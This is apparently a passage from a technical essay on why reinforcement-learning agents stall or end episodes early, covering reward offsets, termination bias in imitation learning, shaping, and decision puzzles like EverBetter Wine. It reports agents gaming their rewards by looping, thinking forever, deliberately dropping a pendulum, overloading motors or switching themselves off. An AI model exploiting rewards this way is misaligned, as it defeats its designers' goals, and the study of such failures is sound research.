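The incentive to stall comes from treating each thought as a step in time. In *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026), the agent instead refines its internal picture of the current state up to eight times within a single step of the environment, and it learns when to stop and act. The discount factor therefore applies once per action, however long the agent thinks. Extra thinking doesn't discount a later loss any further, so the agent can't gain by stalling. The limit of eight refinements would prevent endless thinking in any case.

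Thinking no longer reduces the return through discounting, so Salla and Stepputtis add a separate penalty for each refinement to give the agent an incentive to stop. Across twelve tasks, their agent used an average of 3.3 refinements per decision. It earned more than the best agent with a fixed number of refinements on seven tasks, the same on one and less on four.

They also analyse an ideal agent that subtracts a fixed amount c for each refinement. Another refinement is worthwhile only if it raises the value by more than c, whether that value is positive or negative. If c is 0.02 and the current value is −1, the next refinement must lead to a value above −0.98, whereas a thought in Hanna and Corrado's model need only lead to a value above −1.11.

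Stopping at the first refinement that isn't worthwhile is optimal only if each refinement helps no more than the one before. Salla and Stepputtis note that otherwise an unhelpful step can be worth taking to reach a later one. Policy iteration in a thought MDP can find such pairs of steps, but it needs more than one round. Suppose the agent's value is 0.5 now, still 0.5 after one thought, and 1 after two, with γ = 0.9. In the first round, the agent learns only that the second thought is worthwhile, which raises the value after the first thought to 0.9. In the next round, the first thought is worth 0.81, which is more than the current 0.5, so the agent learns to take both.

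## Does adding a constant to every reward remove the incentive to stall?

If an agent stalls because its rewards are negative, the designer could add a constant, called a reward offset, to make them all non-negative. Whether this works depends on which steps receive the offset. If every step of an endless task receives it, including steps spent waiting, the agent's preferences don't change and it still stalls. If only environment actions receive it, acting becomes more attractive, but the agent may no longer have a reason to finish the task.

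### Adding the constant to every step

Adding a constant b to every reward does not remove the incentive to stall if the agent receives b on every step, forever. The agent then gains an extra b/(1 − γ) in total, whatever it does. Waiting is better than acting when V is below w/(1 − γ), and the constant raises both sides by b/(1 − γ), so the result of the comparison does not change. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding any constant leaves the best policy unchanged.

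In the earlier corridor example with γ = 0.9, each move gives the robot a reward of −1 and each thought gives 0. Walking to the dock from cell 7 is worth −2.71, so thinking forever, which is worth 0, is better. Suppose the designer adds 2 to every step and the task never ends, so the robot keeps receiving 2 per step after it reaches the dock. A move then gives +1 and a thought gives +2. Walking to the dock is now worth 17.29, with 2.71 from the discounted rewards on the way and 14.58 from those afterwards. Thinking forever is worth 20, so it is still better by 2.71.

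No reward in this version is negative, but the robot stalls. Hanna and Corrado's assumption of non-negative rewards rules out stalling only because they also fix the reward for a thought at zero. Adding the same positive constant to every reward can't meet both conditions, because thoughts would then earn a reward too.

### Adding the constant to actions only

Suppose the designer adds 2 to the reward for each environment action and leaves the reward for thoughts at 0. The episode now ends at the dock, as it did originally. Each move gives +1, so walking to the dock is worth +2.71 and thinking forever is worth 0. But stepping back and forth between two cells forever also gives 1 per step and is worth 10, so the robot now has an incentive to stall by moving instead of by thinking.

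No other offset on actions would help. The robot thinks forever if a move still has a negative reward after the offset, and wanders forever if a move has a positive one. An offset of exactly 1 gives every move a reward of 0, so walking, thinking and wandering all earn the same total.

An offset can work if reaching the goal earns its own reward. Suppose entering the dock adds 2, so that the three moves from cell 7 give −1, −1 and +1. We saw earlier that this sequence is worth −1.09, so without an offset the robot stalls. Any offset between about 0.40 and 1.22 makes walking to the dock the best choice. Below that range the trip still has negative value, and above it wandering is worth more than docking. From cell 1, nine moves away, the offset must be between about 0.86 and 1.22.

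The right offset therefore depends on the goal reward, the distances and the discount factor. An offset of 1 removes the stalling in this corridor, but it also changes the task. It cancels the penalty for each move, so only discounting gives the robot a reason to hurry.

### The implicit zero at the end of an episode

An agent that can end the episode can avoid the added constant, because it receives no reward after a terminal state. Ending the episode is therefore equivalent to receiving zero on every later step, and adding a constant to all the other rewards doesn't change those zeros.

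The table gives the value of three policies for the robot in cell 7, with no extra reward for the dock.

| Change to the rewards | Walk to the dock | Think forever | Wander forever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.71 | 0 | −10 | Think |
| +2 on every step, including in the dock forever | 17.29 | 20 | 10 | Think |
| +2 on actions, until the dock | 2.71 | 0 | 10 | Wander |
| +2 on every step, until the dock | 2.71 | 20 | 10 | Think |
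| −2 on every step, until the dock | −8.13 | −20 | −30 | Walk |

If the designer adds 2 to the reward at every step but the rewards stop when the agent reaches the dock, the return from thinking exceeds the return from walking by 17.29 instead of 2.71. The offset therefore makes the incentive to stall more than six times as large.

Subtracting 2 from the reward at every step has the opposite effect. All the rewards are now negative, so the robot should walk to the dock, which is the only way to stop receiving them. From cell 7, subtracting anything above about 0.37 is enough to make walking to the dock the better choice.

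This works only if the agent can't end the episode with a smaller penalty. Suppose the robot can also switch itself off. This takes one step, ends the episode and has a reward of 0 before any offset. Without an offset, switching off and thinking forever are both worth 0. If the designer subtracts 2 from every step, switching off is worth −2, compared with −8.13 for walking and −20 for thinking, so the robot switches itself off instead of stalling.

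### Death and the range of rewards

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the same effect in AIXI, a mathematical model of an idealised, generally intelligent agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. (Mathematicians call this a semimeasure.) Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, which means that it stops observing, acting and receiving rewards.

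They prove (Theorem 5) that this kind of death has exactly the same effect on the value of every policy as entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. The zero arises because the sum of rewards has no terms after death, so nobody has to write it into the agent.

The next two results concern a version of the agent that knows its true environment and has at least one action whose value isn't zero. Suppose that some action leads to certain, immediate death:

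- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids that action (Theorem 7). Death is worth 0, and some other action is worth more.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent takes that action, or another equally lethal one (Theorem 8). Death is still worth 0, and surviving is worth less.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 from each of them changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues point out that such a shift normally wouldn't affect an agent's behaviour, but it does here because the reward for death stays the same.

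An agent that can think forever at zero reward is on the boundary between the two cases. It gets 0 whether it dies or keeps thinking, so either option avoids a loss.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that agents that seek death could be useful, because such an agent might destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way, before it could become dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk and would need a relatively safe way to end its own operation.

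An agent also has to believe that it can die. AIXI learns from a single life, in which it only observes its own survival. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated chance of death falls towards zero along the course it follows, even if that course is dangerous. It may still expect to die from an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. Agents in ordinary reinforcement learning go through many episodes, so they can learn from experience how to end one.

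Adding a constant can change an agent's attitude to risk even when no reward is negative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 follow-up by Wyeth and Hutter, describes an environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, halving each step. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

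If we subtract 0.6 from both rewards, the safe policy is worth 0.4 and the risky one about 0.47. Both rewards are still positive, but the agent now does better by taking the risk, because it loses less if the rewards stop.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability represents death. They think it could just as naturally represent ignorance about what comes next, and they explore a rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, so both interpretations give the same values.

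Adding a constant to every reward affects the two interpretations differently. Under the pessimistic rule, the constant shifts the worst continuation along with all the other rewards, so the agent's preferences don't change. But Wyeth and Hutter don't argue that an ignorant agent should be pessimistic. Whether the agent switches from avoiding death to seeking it therefore depends on what the agent assumes happens after its model's predictions run out.

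### Survival bias and termination bias

Researchers encountered the implicit zero when training agents to imitate experts. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward for steps that look more like the expert's. Let D be the classifier's estimated probability that a step came from the expert. Two common choices for the reward were −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

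Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the sign of the rewards could matter more than the demonstrations. An agent could gain by staying in the episode instead of completing the task if rewards were positive, or by ending the episode early if they were negative. They credited Ng, Harada and Russell with describing the looping behaviour in 1999.

In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent could instead go back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first move before finishing. Going back has a reward near zero, because the expert never does it, but the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is better only if the first move's reward is less than about 2% of the final move's. With an ideal classifier, the first move's reward is about 63% of the final move's,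 so looping earns a higher total discounted reward. With the same rewards, one extra loop would increase that total at any γ above about 0.73.

Kostrikov and colleagues also trained the Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with a classifier that always output 0.5. The reward was therefore the same positive number on every step and contained no information about the expert. The robot still reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than a robot trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Staying upright prolongs the episode, so a constant reward was enough to teach much of the task.

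The same positive reward function failed when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With 600 human demonstrations, the arm completely failed to learn the experts' behaviour.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) called the two problems survival bias and termination bias. They analysed a perfect classifier that gives a fixed reward for each expert step and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish, or it can alternate forever between a wrong step and a correct one. Looping is better whenever γ is above about 0.618, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth 4.7 times as much as finishing.

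They then trained agents in five small grid worlds. In two, only success ended the episode. In the other three, failure also ended it, for example when the agent opened the wrong door or stepped into lava. They also tested a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. The table shows the share of test runs that succeeded.

| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Choose a door | Two doors in order | Lava |
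|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with positive rewards kept going until the time limit. A constant negative reward was enough for agents to solve the empty room, where only reaching the goal ended the episode. When there were four doors and any of them ended the episode, agents with the same negative reward chose the right one only 38% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

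The neutral reward did at least as well as the others in every grid world, but Jena and colleagues used only three training runs per method. Their argument for it also assumes a perfect classifier that gives equal and opposite rewards for right and wrong steps. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that, with the same formula, an agent often learns to end the episode early because most of its rewards are negative at the start of training, when it is easy to tell apart from an expert. A reward that can take either sign may therefore still be biased in practice.

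*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a simple test of this problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or it can end the episode early by moving to a third state. Every reward is +1 in the task EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. The tasks differ only by a constant of 2 in every reward, but the best policy is to keep the episode going in EarlyTerm+ and to end it in EarlyTerm−.

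Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third had the opposite pattern. A researcher who tried only one task could therefore have mistaken a bias in the code for successful imitation.

In these experiments, the offset was a by-product of the agents learning their rewards. Kobayashi (2023) added one deliberately in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*. In one task, an agent had to balance a simulated double pendulum, and the episode ended if the pendulum fell. The original rewards were positive, with a maximum of 10 per step. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from each reward and kept the standard assumption that the value after an episode ends is zero. One algorithm's average score fell from about 5,500 to 36, and another's from about 8,700 to 36.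 The agents had learned to let the pendulum fall repeatedly, because ending the episode stopped the penalties.

Kobayashi observed the same behaviour in a physical robot that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. Its reward was always negative, and an episode ended if a motor drew too much current. When the estimated value of ending was zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. It learned to swing properly when Kobayashi set that value below zero. He ran only three trials per method on the robot, but the result agrees with the much larger effect in simulation.

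### Making the end of an episode explicit

One fix, from Kostrikov and colleagues, is to add an absorbing state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. If each step there gives a reward r_a, the return from the final step is its own reward plus γr_a/(1 − γ). Their algorithm learns r_a from the demonstrations. An extra input marks the absorbing state, and the classifier estimates whether the expert would have reached it. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

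An absorbing state turns an episode back into an endless task. If the designer also adds the offset to that state's reward, the agent keeps receiving the offset after the episode ends. The second row of the first table shows the result for the corridor, where walking is worth 17.29 and thinking forever is worth 20. The offset then doesn't change which behavior is worth more, so the original incentive to stall returns.

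A single absorbing state can't distinguish between different endings. Jena and colleagues tested their version of the method in their grid worlds. It always succeeded in the empty room but chose the right door only 26% of the time, perhaps because opening any door led to the same rewarding state. Unlike the original, their version learned only from the agent's latest behaviour, so these results don't show how well the original would have done.

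The missing constant also matters when agents learn rewards from human preferences, which is how developers have trained many chatbots. The training data typically consist of comparisons between two stretches of behaviour of the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. Yet the constant can determine whether the agent gets more reward by ending an episode or continuing it.

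In Freire and colleagues' diagnostic tasks, all equally long stretches of behavior had the same total reward, so a preference-based algorithm learned nothing from comparing them. The agent kept whatever reward function it had started with, and its performance ranged from random to expert across training runs.

Knox and colleagues found that they could predict the resulting bias from the total reward of loops, meaning paths that return to their starting point. Without discounting, an agent never finishes if some loop has a positive total reward, because it can repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent heads for an ending. In 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, they compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the step it rated highest. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the best loop's total correctly predicted which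 would do better in 73 of them.

One suggested fix is to include steps in the absorbing state in the training data, with their reward set to 0. This gives the learned rewards a reference point, which moved them closer to the right level in experiments but didn't remove the error completely. Another option is to make every episode the same length, so that the constant adds the same total to every policy's return. In language model training, comparing each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt also cancels a constant added to every reward.

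### Why an offset can change what an agent learns

An offset doesn't change the best policy in an endless task, but it can still affect which policy the agent finds. Many agents estimate the return from each step, and these estimates usually start near zero. Adding b to every reward raises the correct values by b/(1 − γ) but doesn't change the starting estimates. Sun and colleagues show that this is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and lowering every starting estimate by b/(1 − γ). For example, an offset of −0.5 with γ = 0.99 has the same effect as raising every starting estimate by 50.

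Suppose a robot always takes the step with the highest estimate, all its estimates start at 0, and its first step happens to be a thought. If the designer has added 2 to every reward, the estimate for thinking rises above 0, so the robot keeps thinking and never tries anything else. If the designer has subtracted 2, the estimate for thinking falls below 0 and the robot tries a move instead. The same policy is best in both cases, but adding a positive constant to discourage stalling can make the robot settle on stalling sooner.

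In experiments by Sun and colleagues, negative offsets encouraged exploration. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward helped a standard algorithm on a set of exploration tasks that included *Mountain Car*. These episodes end at the goal, so a negative offset also gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, and exploration may not explain the whole improvement.

Positive offsets helped when the agent learned only from a fixed set of recorded data. Adding 8 to every reward was usually enough to improve the results. Actions missing from the data kept their low starting estimates, so the agent avoided them. This caution helps an agent that can't test its guesses, but it makes an agent that can explore less likely to discover a better alternative to waiting.

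### Potential-based shaping

Designers sometimes want to add rewards that speed up learning without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to do this in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A step from state s to state s′ then receives an additional reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. If terminal states have a potential of 0 and the other potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains after a complete run. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount.

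In an endless task, adding a constant b to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping, in which every state has a potential of −b/(1 − γ). In a task that ends, the terminal state's potential must be 0, so shaping adds b/(1 − γ) to the final reward instead of b. With b = 2 and γ = 0.9, the robot would get an extra 20 for entering the dock, which is worth the same as 2 per step forever. An ordinary offset adds only 2 on that step, which is why it can change the robot's preferences.

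Potential-based shaping can make a task much easier to learn. According to Knox and colleagues, Ng and colleagues identified the optimal value as a particularly good potential. With this potential, the best action in each state has an expected reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative expected reward, so the agent can choose well by looking only one step ahead.

But shaping can't remove an incentive to stall, because it doesn't change how the agent's policies rank. In the original corridor, where a thought has a reward of 0 and a move has a reward of −1, the optimal value is 0 everywhere, so using it as the potential would not change the rewards. Suppose the designer instead uses the value of walking straight to the dock, which is −2.71 in cell 7, −1.9 in cell 8 and −1 in cell 9. Each move towards the dock now has a reward of 0, which removes the apparent penalty for acting. But a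 thought in cell 7 now has a reward of 0.9 × (−2.71) + 2.71, or about 0.27, so thinking forever is worth 2.71. Walking to the dock is worth 0, so the robot still gains 2.71 by stalling.

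## Can an agent stall when no reward is negative?

Non-negative rewards remove the incentive to put off a loss, but an agent can still stall by putting off a gain. This can happen if the gain grows while the agent waits, or if the agent discounts future rewards in a way that leads it to keep revising its plans. An agent may also stall because waiting is rewarded, for example when a reward for every step makes it worthwhile to prolong the episode.

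### Prizes that grow

Suppose an agent can collect a prize at any step, waiting has a reward of 0, and the prize grows by a fraction g with each step. Waiting one more step multiplies the discounted prize by γ(1 + g). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and g = 5%, this factor is 0.945, so the agent should collect at once. With g = 20%, the factor is 1.08, so it is always better to wait one more step. Waiting is better whenever g exceeds 1/γ − 1, which is about 11% here.

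There is no optimal policy, because for every plan to collect the prize there is a better plan that collects it later. An agent that waits whenever collecting one step later would be better therefore never collects, and gets 0. That is the worst possible return here, although it was the best possible return when acting brought a loss.

If the agent discounts future rewards, a cap on the prize keeps it from waiting forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a prize that starts at 1, grows by 20% per step and can't exceed 100, the agent should wait 25 steps. The prize is then about 95, with a discounted value of 6.85. Waiting another step would raise the prize by less than 5%, which is too little to make up for the 10% lost to discounting.

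Growth can also slow down without ever stopping. Suppose the prize at time t is t/(t + 1), which gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. With γ = 0.9, its discounted value is 0.45 at t = 1, 0.540 at t = 2, 0.547 at t = 3 and 0.525 at t = 4, so the best time is t = 3. The agent gains by waiting another step whenever (t + 1)² is less than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, it should wait until t = 31. Without discounting there is no best time, since the prize keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it.

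### EverBetter Wine and lazy immortals

The philosopher John Pollock described a problem of this kind in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. A bottle of EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever", so whatever date its owner picks to drink it, a later date would be better. But an owner who keeps waiting for a better date never drinks the wine, which wastes it.

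*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses a related puzzle. A man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven. Each evening, before he can enjoy the days in Heaven he has earned, he gets the same offer again. He always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

Non-negative rewards wouldn't help him. If we scored a day in Hell as 0, in Purgatory as 1 and in Heaven as 2, each deal would still look like a gain of 1. Discounting would help, though. With γ = 0.9, his best plan is to accept two deals and then take his four days in Heaven.

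Arntzenius and colleagues argue that the man goes wrong by judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. But they don't think this settles every such puzzle. When no option is best, they see no single answer to what one should do. If the payoff has an upper limit, they suggest a vague guideline, to choose a large number. For the prize of t/(t + 1), waiting until t = 99 gives 0.99, and no other plan beats that by more than 0.01. If the payoff has no limit, they can only rank the options against each other.

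They also stress the value of being able to bind oneself. Someone who can commit to opening the bottle in thirty years will get to drink it. Without that ability, the person will have the same reason to wait then as today. They think such a person may be perfectly rational at every step and still end up with nothing.

A reinforcement learning agent could get a similar result by acting randomly. If it collects the prize of t/(t + 1) with a probability of 1% at each step, it is certain to collect eventually, and its average prize is about 0.95. It does this with a rule that never changes and without counting the steps.

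Pollock later gave up on the idea of a best plan, arguing in *Plans And Decisions* (2005) that no definition of an optimal plan can make finding one the aim of rational decision-making. He proposes a process that never ends and has no precise target. This is plausible for an agent with many changing goals, but it might not get the bottle opened, because an agent that adopts every improvement it finds could keep replacing its chosen date with a later one.

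Marcus Hutter raised the same difficulty for AIXI, the idealised agent from the discussion of death, and remarked that immortal agents are lazy. Hutter (2007) treats it as part of the horizon problem, the question of how far ahead an agent should look. In his example, an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days off. A day of work has a reward of 0 and a day off has a reward of 1. With a lifespan of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. Repeatedly working for 2 days and resting for 4 would give only about 73 days off.

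The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before its holiday. If it lives forever and doesn't discount, it can always improve its plan by working another day first, so it never takes a holiday and its total reward is 0. If it discounts with γ = 0.9 instead, it should work for three days, take nine days off, and repeat.

### What all-positive and all-negative rewards guarantee

In 1967, David Blackwell analysed positive dynamic programming, in which no reward is below zero, a year after Ralph Strauch analysed negative dynamic programming, in which no reward is above zero. Both theories add up rewards over an endless run without discounting. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, gives short proofs of their main results, which are nearly mirror images of each other.

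| Claim | No reward below zero | No reward above zero |
|---|---|---|
| A policy is optimal if no change to a single step improves it | True | Can fail |
| A policy is optimal if it always takes the best step according to the optimal values | Can fail | True |

Suppose no reward is negative and no single-step change improves a policy. Ross applies the single-step condition repeatedly to show that following any other policy for n steps and then returning to the original doesn't help either. The original policy can't earn a negative total after those n steps, so its value from the start is at least what the other policy collects in n steps. This holds for every n, so the original policy is optimal. Ross notes that the proof works even if some rewards are negative, as long as the policy's value is never negative.

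In the negative case, a policy can pass the single-step test without being optimal. Ross gives an example like Bertsekas's, in which the policy of leaving for a reward of −1 passes the test although staying forever gives a total reward of 0. He shows that with finitely many states and actions, the test is reliable if every alternative step is strictly worse, so it can fail only when an alternative ties with the policy's own step.

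The second row of the table matters more for an agent that puts off a gain. In an example that Ross credits to Strauch, an agent in state i can accept a final reward of 1 − 1/i or move to state i + 1 with no reward. This is the prize of t/(t + 1) again, with i = t + 1. Every state has an optimal value of 1 because the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes. Accepting gives less than 1, while waiting leads to a state worth 1, so an agent that follows the optimal values always waits and gets 0, even though it knows the exact value of every state.

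*Convergent Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk, 1975) gives two conditions that an optimal policy must meet when the absolute values of the rewards have a finite total under every policy. The policy must be "conserving", meaning that no step gives up any of the optimal value, and "equalizing", meaning that the value still to be collected shrinks to zero over time. An agent that waits forever in Strauch's example is conserving, since every state is worth 1, but it is not equalizing, because the value still to be collected stays at 1.

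When rewards are all negative, a conserving policy is enough. An agent can avoid losses by putting them off forever, but if it does the same with gains, it never receives them.

### When an optimal policy exists

Strauch's example has infinitely many states. Hordijk proves that an optimal policy exists if the agent has finitely many states and finitely many choices in each, but that policy need not finish the task. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, show that a policy with some chance of never finishing may be optimal if the agent can go round a loop whose total reward is zero or positive.

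An agent can stall with only three states if it has infinitely many choices. In an example from Hordijk, the agent can win either 2 or 1, and it chooses its chances at each step. If it chooses a chance b of winning 2, it must accept a chance of at least b² of winning only 1. Otherwise it stays in place and tries again. With b = 0.1, it wins about 1.91 on average and takes about nine steps. With b = 0.01, it wins about 1.99 and takes about 99 steps. Lowering b always raises the average win until b reaches 0, where the agent never wins anything, so no b is best. With γ = 0.9, later wins are worth less, and the best b is about 0.6.

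Discounting doesn't prevent stalling if the prize can grow fast enough. Peerzada (2024), in a critique that shares the title of Blackwell's *Positive Dynamic Programming*, describes Blackwell's example. In state n, an agent can collect 2ⁿ − 1 or wait. If it waits, there is a one-in-two chance that the process ends with no reward, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.5. Otherwise it moves to state n + 1. The prizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each one more than double the one before. From state 1, collecting at once gives a reward of 1, and collecting after one, two or three waits gives an expected reward of 1.5, 1.75 or 1.875. The expected reward gets closer to 2 with each extra wait but never reaches it, and an agent that keeps waiting forever gets 0.

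A rule that fixes one action for each state earns nothing unless it collects in some state. If it collects in state n, it gets 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1 less than the optimal value there. For large n, that shortfall is proportionally tiny, so a rule that waits until state 20 and then collects comes within about one part in a million of the optimal value in every state.

The same problem can arise in a thought MDP, even though every reward is non-negative. Suppose an answer takes two steps, and the agent makes mistakes only on the second, with probability 1/i in its i-th thought state. A correct answer has a reward of 1, and each thought leads to the next thought state. Without discounting, one more thought always looks better than starting the answer, so a round of policy improvement selects thinking in every thought state. Each thought leads to a better sub-policy, as Theorem 5 requires, but the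 agent never answers, so its return falls to 0.

The agent would stop stalling in the next round, because it will have learned to get the second step right, making answering worth 1 and thinking forever worth 0. With γ = 0.9, it wouldn't stall at all, because it would start its answer after at most three thoughts. Hanna and Corrado's assumption therefore doesn't rule out stalling without a discount factor below 1, and designers usually set the factor to 1 for language models. A limit on the length of the text would also prevent endless thinking, but the agent might then think until it reaches the limit.

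### Other reasons to assume non-negative rewards

Many theorems assume non-negative rewards for reasons unrelated to delay. One reason is that an undiscounted sum must have a definite value. A sum of non-negative numbers either approaches a limit or grows to infinity, but the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Hordijk can allow rewards of both signs only because of his assumption about finite totals.

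Non-negative rewards also make the optimal values easier to calculate. One can start with an estimate of 0 for every state, then work out the best return over one step, two steps, and so on. Peerzada reports Blackwell's result that these estimates approach the optimal values if the agent has countably many actions. Ross warns that the estimates may approach the wrong values when rewards are negative.

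Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that, if rewards are non-negative, the states are countable and the optimal values are finite, some fixed rule comes within any chosen percentage of the optimal value in every state. In his counterexample for negative rewards, as Peerzada describes it, an agent repeatedly picks a number n and then has a 1/n chance of losing a dollar and stopping. If it always picks the same n, it is certain to lose the dollar eventually. If it picks 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000 and so on, its total risk is at most 0.2%. Starting with larger numbers brings the risk arbitrarily close to zero, so the optimal value is 0, and a percentage of 0 leaves no margin for error.

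Sometimes rewards are non-negative because of what they measure. Ross considers a gambler who wants to reach a target before going broke. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 for everything else, so a strategy's value is its probability of success.

### Plans that change from day to day

An agent with a constant discount factor weighs tomorrow against the day after in the same way whether it decides today or tomorrow. People often give extra weight to the present. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin model this in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) by multiplying everything after the current period by an additional factor, β.

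Suppose β is 0.5, there is no other discounting, and a task gives a reward of −1 on the day you do it and 1.5 the next day. Doing it today is worth −1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25. Planning to do it tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−1 + 1.5) = +0.25, because β then discounts both rewards. The agent therefore plans to do it tomorrow, but the next day the values are the same and it puts the task off again.

An agent with a constant discount factor doesn't behave this way. If acting today is worth V, acting tomorrow is worth γV, which has the same sign. With γ = 0.9, the task is worth 0.35 today and about 0.32 tomorrow, so the agent does it today. With γ = 0.5, the task is worth −0.25 today, as it is for the present-biased agent, but doing it tomorrow is also negative, at −0.125, so the agent never does the task or plans to.

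O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who expect to stick to their plans, from sophisticated people, who correctly predict that they won't. In the example above, neither would do the task. The naive person would keep expecting to do it tomorrow, while the sophisticated person would accept a loss of up to 0.25 today in exchange for a way to make tomorrow's plan binding. If the benefit were 2.5, acting today would be worth 0.25, but the naive person would still put it off because acting tomorrow would seem to be worth 0.75.

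With a deadline, naive and sophisticated agents also act at different times. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a student has to write a report on one of four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With β = 0.5, the student counts future losses at half their value. On the first Saturday, a naive student compares losing 3 now with losing what seems like only 2.5 next week, and waits. The same thing happens each week until only the best film is left to miss. A sophisticated student also waits on the first Saturday but realises on the second that further delay would last until the fourth. Missing the last film seems like a loss of 6.5, so the student writes the report on the second Saturday and misses the film worth 5.

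O'Donoghue and Rabin also reverse the example, so that the student has a ticket for only one of the four films.

| Student | Has to miss one film | Can see one film |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Misses the 1st | Sees the 4th |
| Present-biased, naive | Misses the 4th | Sees the 3rd |
| Present-biased, sophisticated | Misses the 2nd | Sees the 1st |

When acting is pleasant, present bias makes the student act too early. Sophistication makes this worse, because a student who expects to give in next week has less reason to wait now.

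Present bias therefore can't make an agent stall under Hanna and Corrado's assumptions, as long as waiting doesn't change the rewards for acting. Thoughts have a reward of 0 and no action has a negative reward, so putting off the action only delays the same gains and gives them less weight. The agent would stall only if waiting had a positive reward. Suppose resting is worth 1 per day, while doing the task is worth 0 that day and an extra 1.5 the next. No reward is negative, but giving up a day's rest has the same effect as a reward of -1 for acting, so the agent again plans to act tomorrow and never does.

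An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can also procrastinate, even if it gives all of those steps equal weight. Suppose it looks ten steps ahead and can collect the prize of t/(t + 1). Its best plan is always to collect at the tenth step. After each wait it can see one step further, so it postpones collecting by one step and never collects. With γ = 0.9, the best time to collect is t = 3, which is within its view from the start, so it collects then.

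## Do trained agents stall in games and simulated tasks?

Trained agents do stall, and in most measured cases they would have earned more by acting. Stalling is sometimes optimal, meaning no policy earns more under the rewards the designer wrote. But an agent can also learn to stall when a better policy exists, because it is still unskilled and its attempts to act lose points.

Suppose an agent gets +1 for each point it wins in Tennis and −1 for each point it loses, and it can avoid playing by never serving. A beginner that wins 20% of its points averages −0.6 per point, so it does better by standing still, which earns 0. With practice the agent might win 70% of its points and average +0.4. But training uses the value of serving under the current policy, which is −0.6. If the agent stops serving, it gets no more practice and may never reach the 50% win rate at which serving breaks even.

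In a small environment, researchers can calculate the best policy exactly, which shows whether the rewards favour an agent's behaviour or the agent has failed to learn a better one. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a study of how to teach reinforcement learning, does this for a grid that contains a goal and several pits. With a reward of +5 for falling into a pit, the agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs. The rewards still favoured the goal, since heading for it was worth 6.38 from the start, against about 4.0 for a pit. A pit is the better choice only if its reward is above about 7.77. The agent had settled on a pit four steps away without exploring enough to learn that the goal, eight steps away, was worth more.

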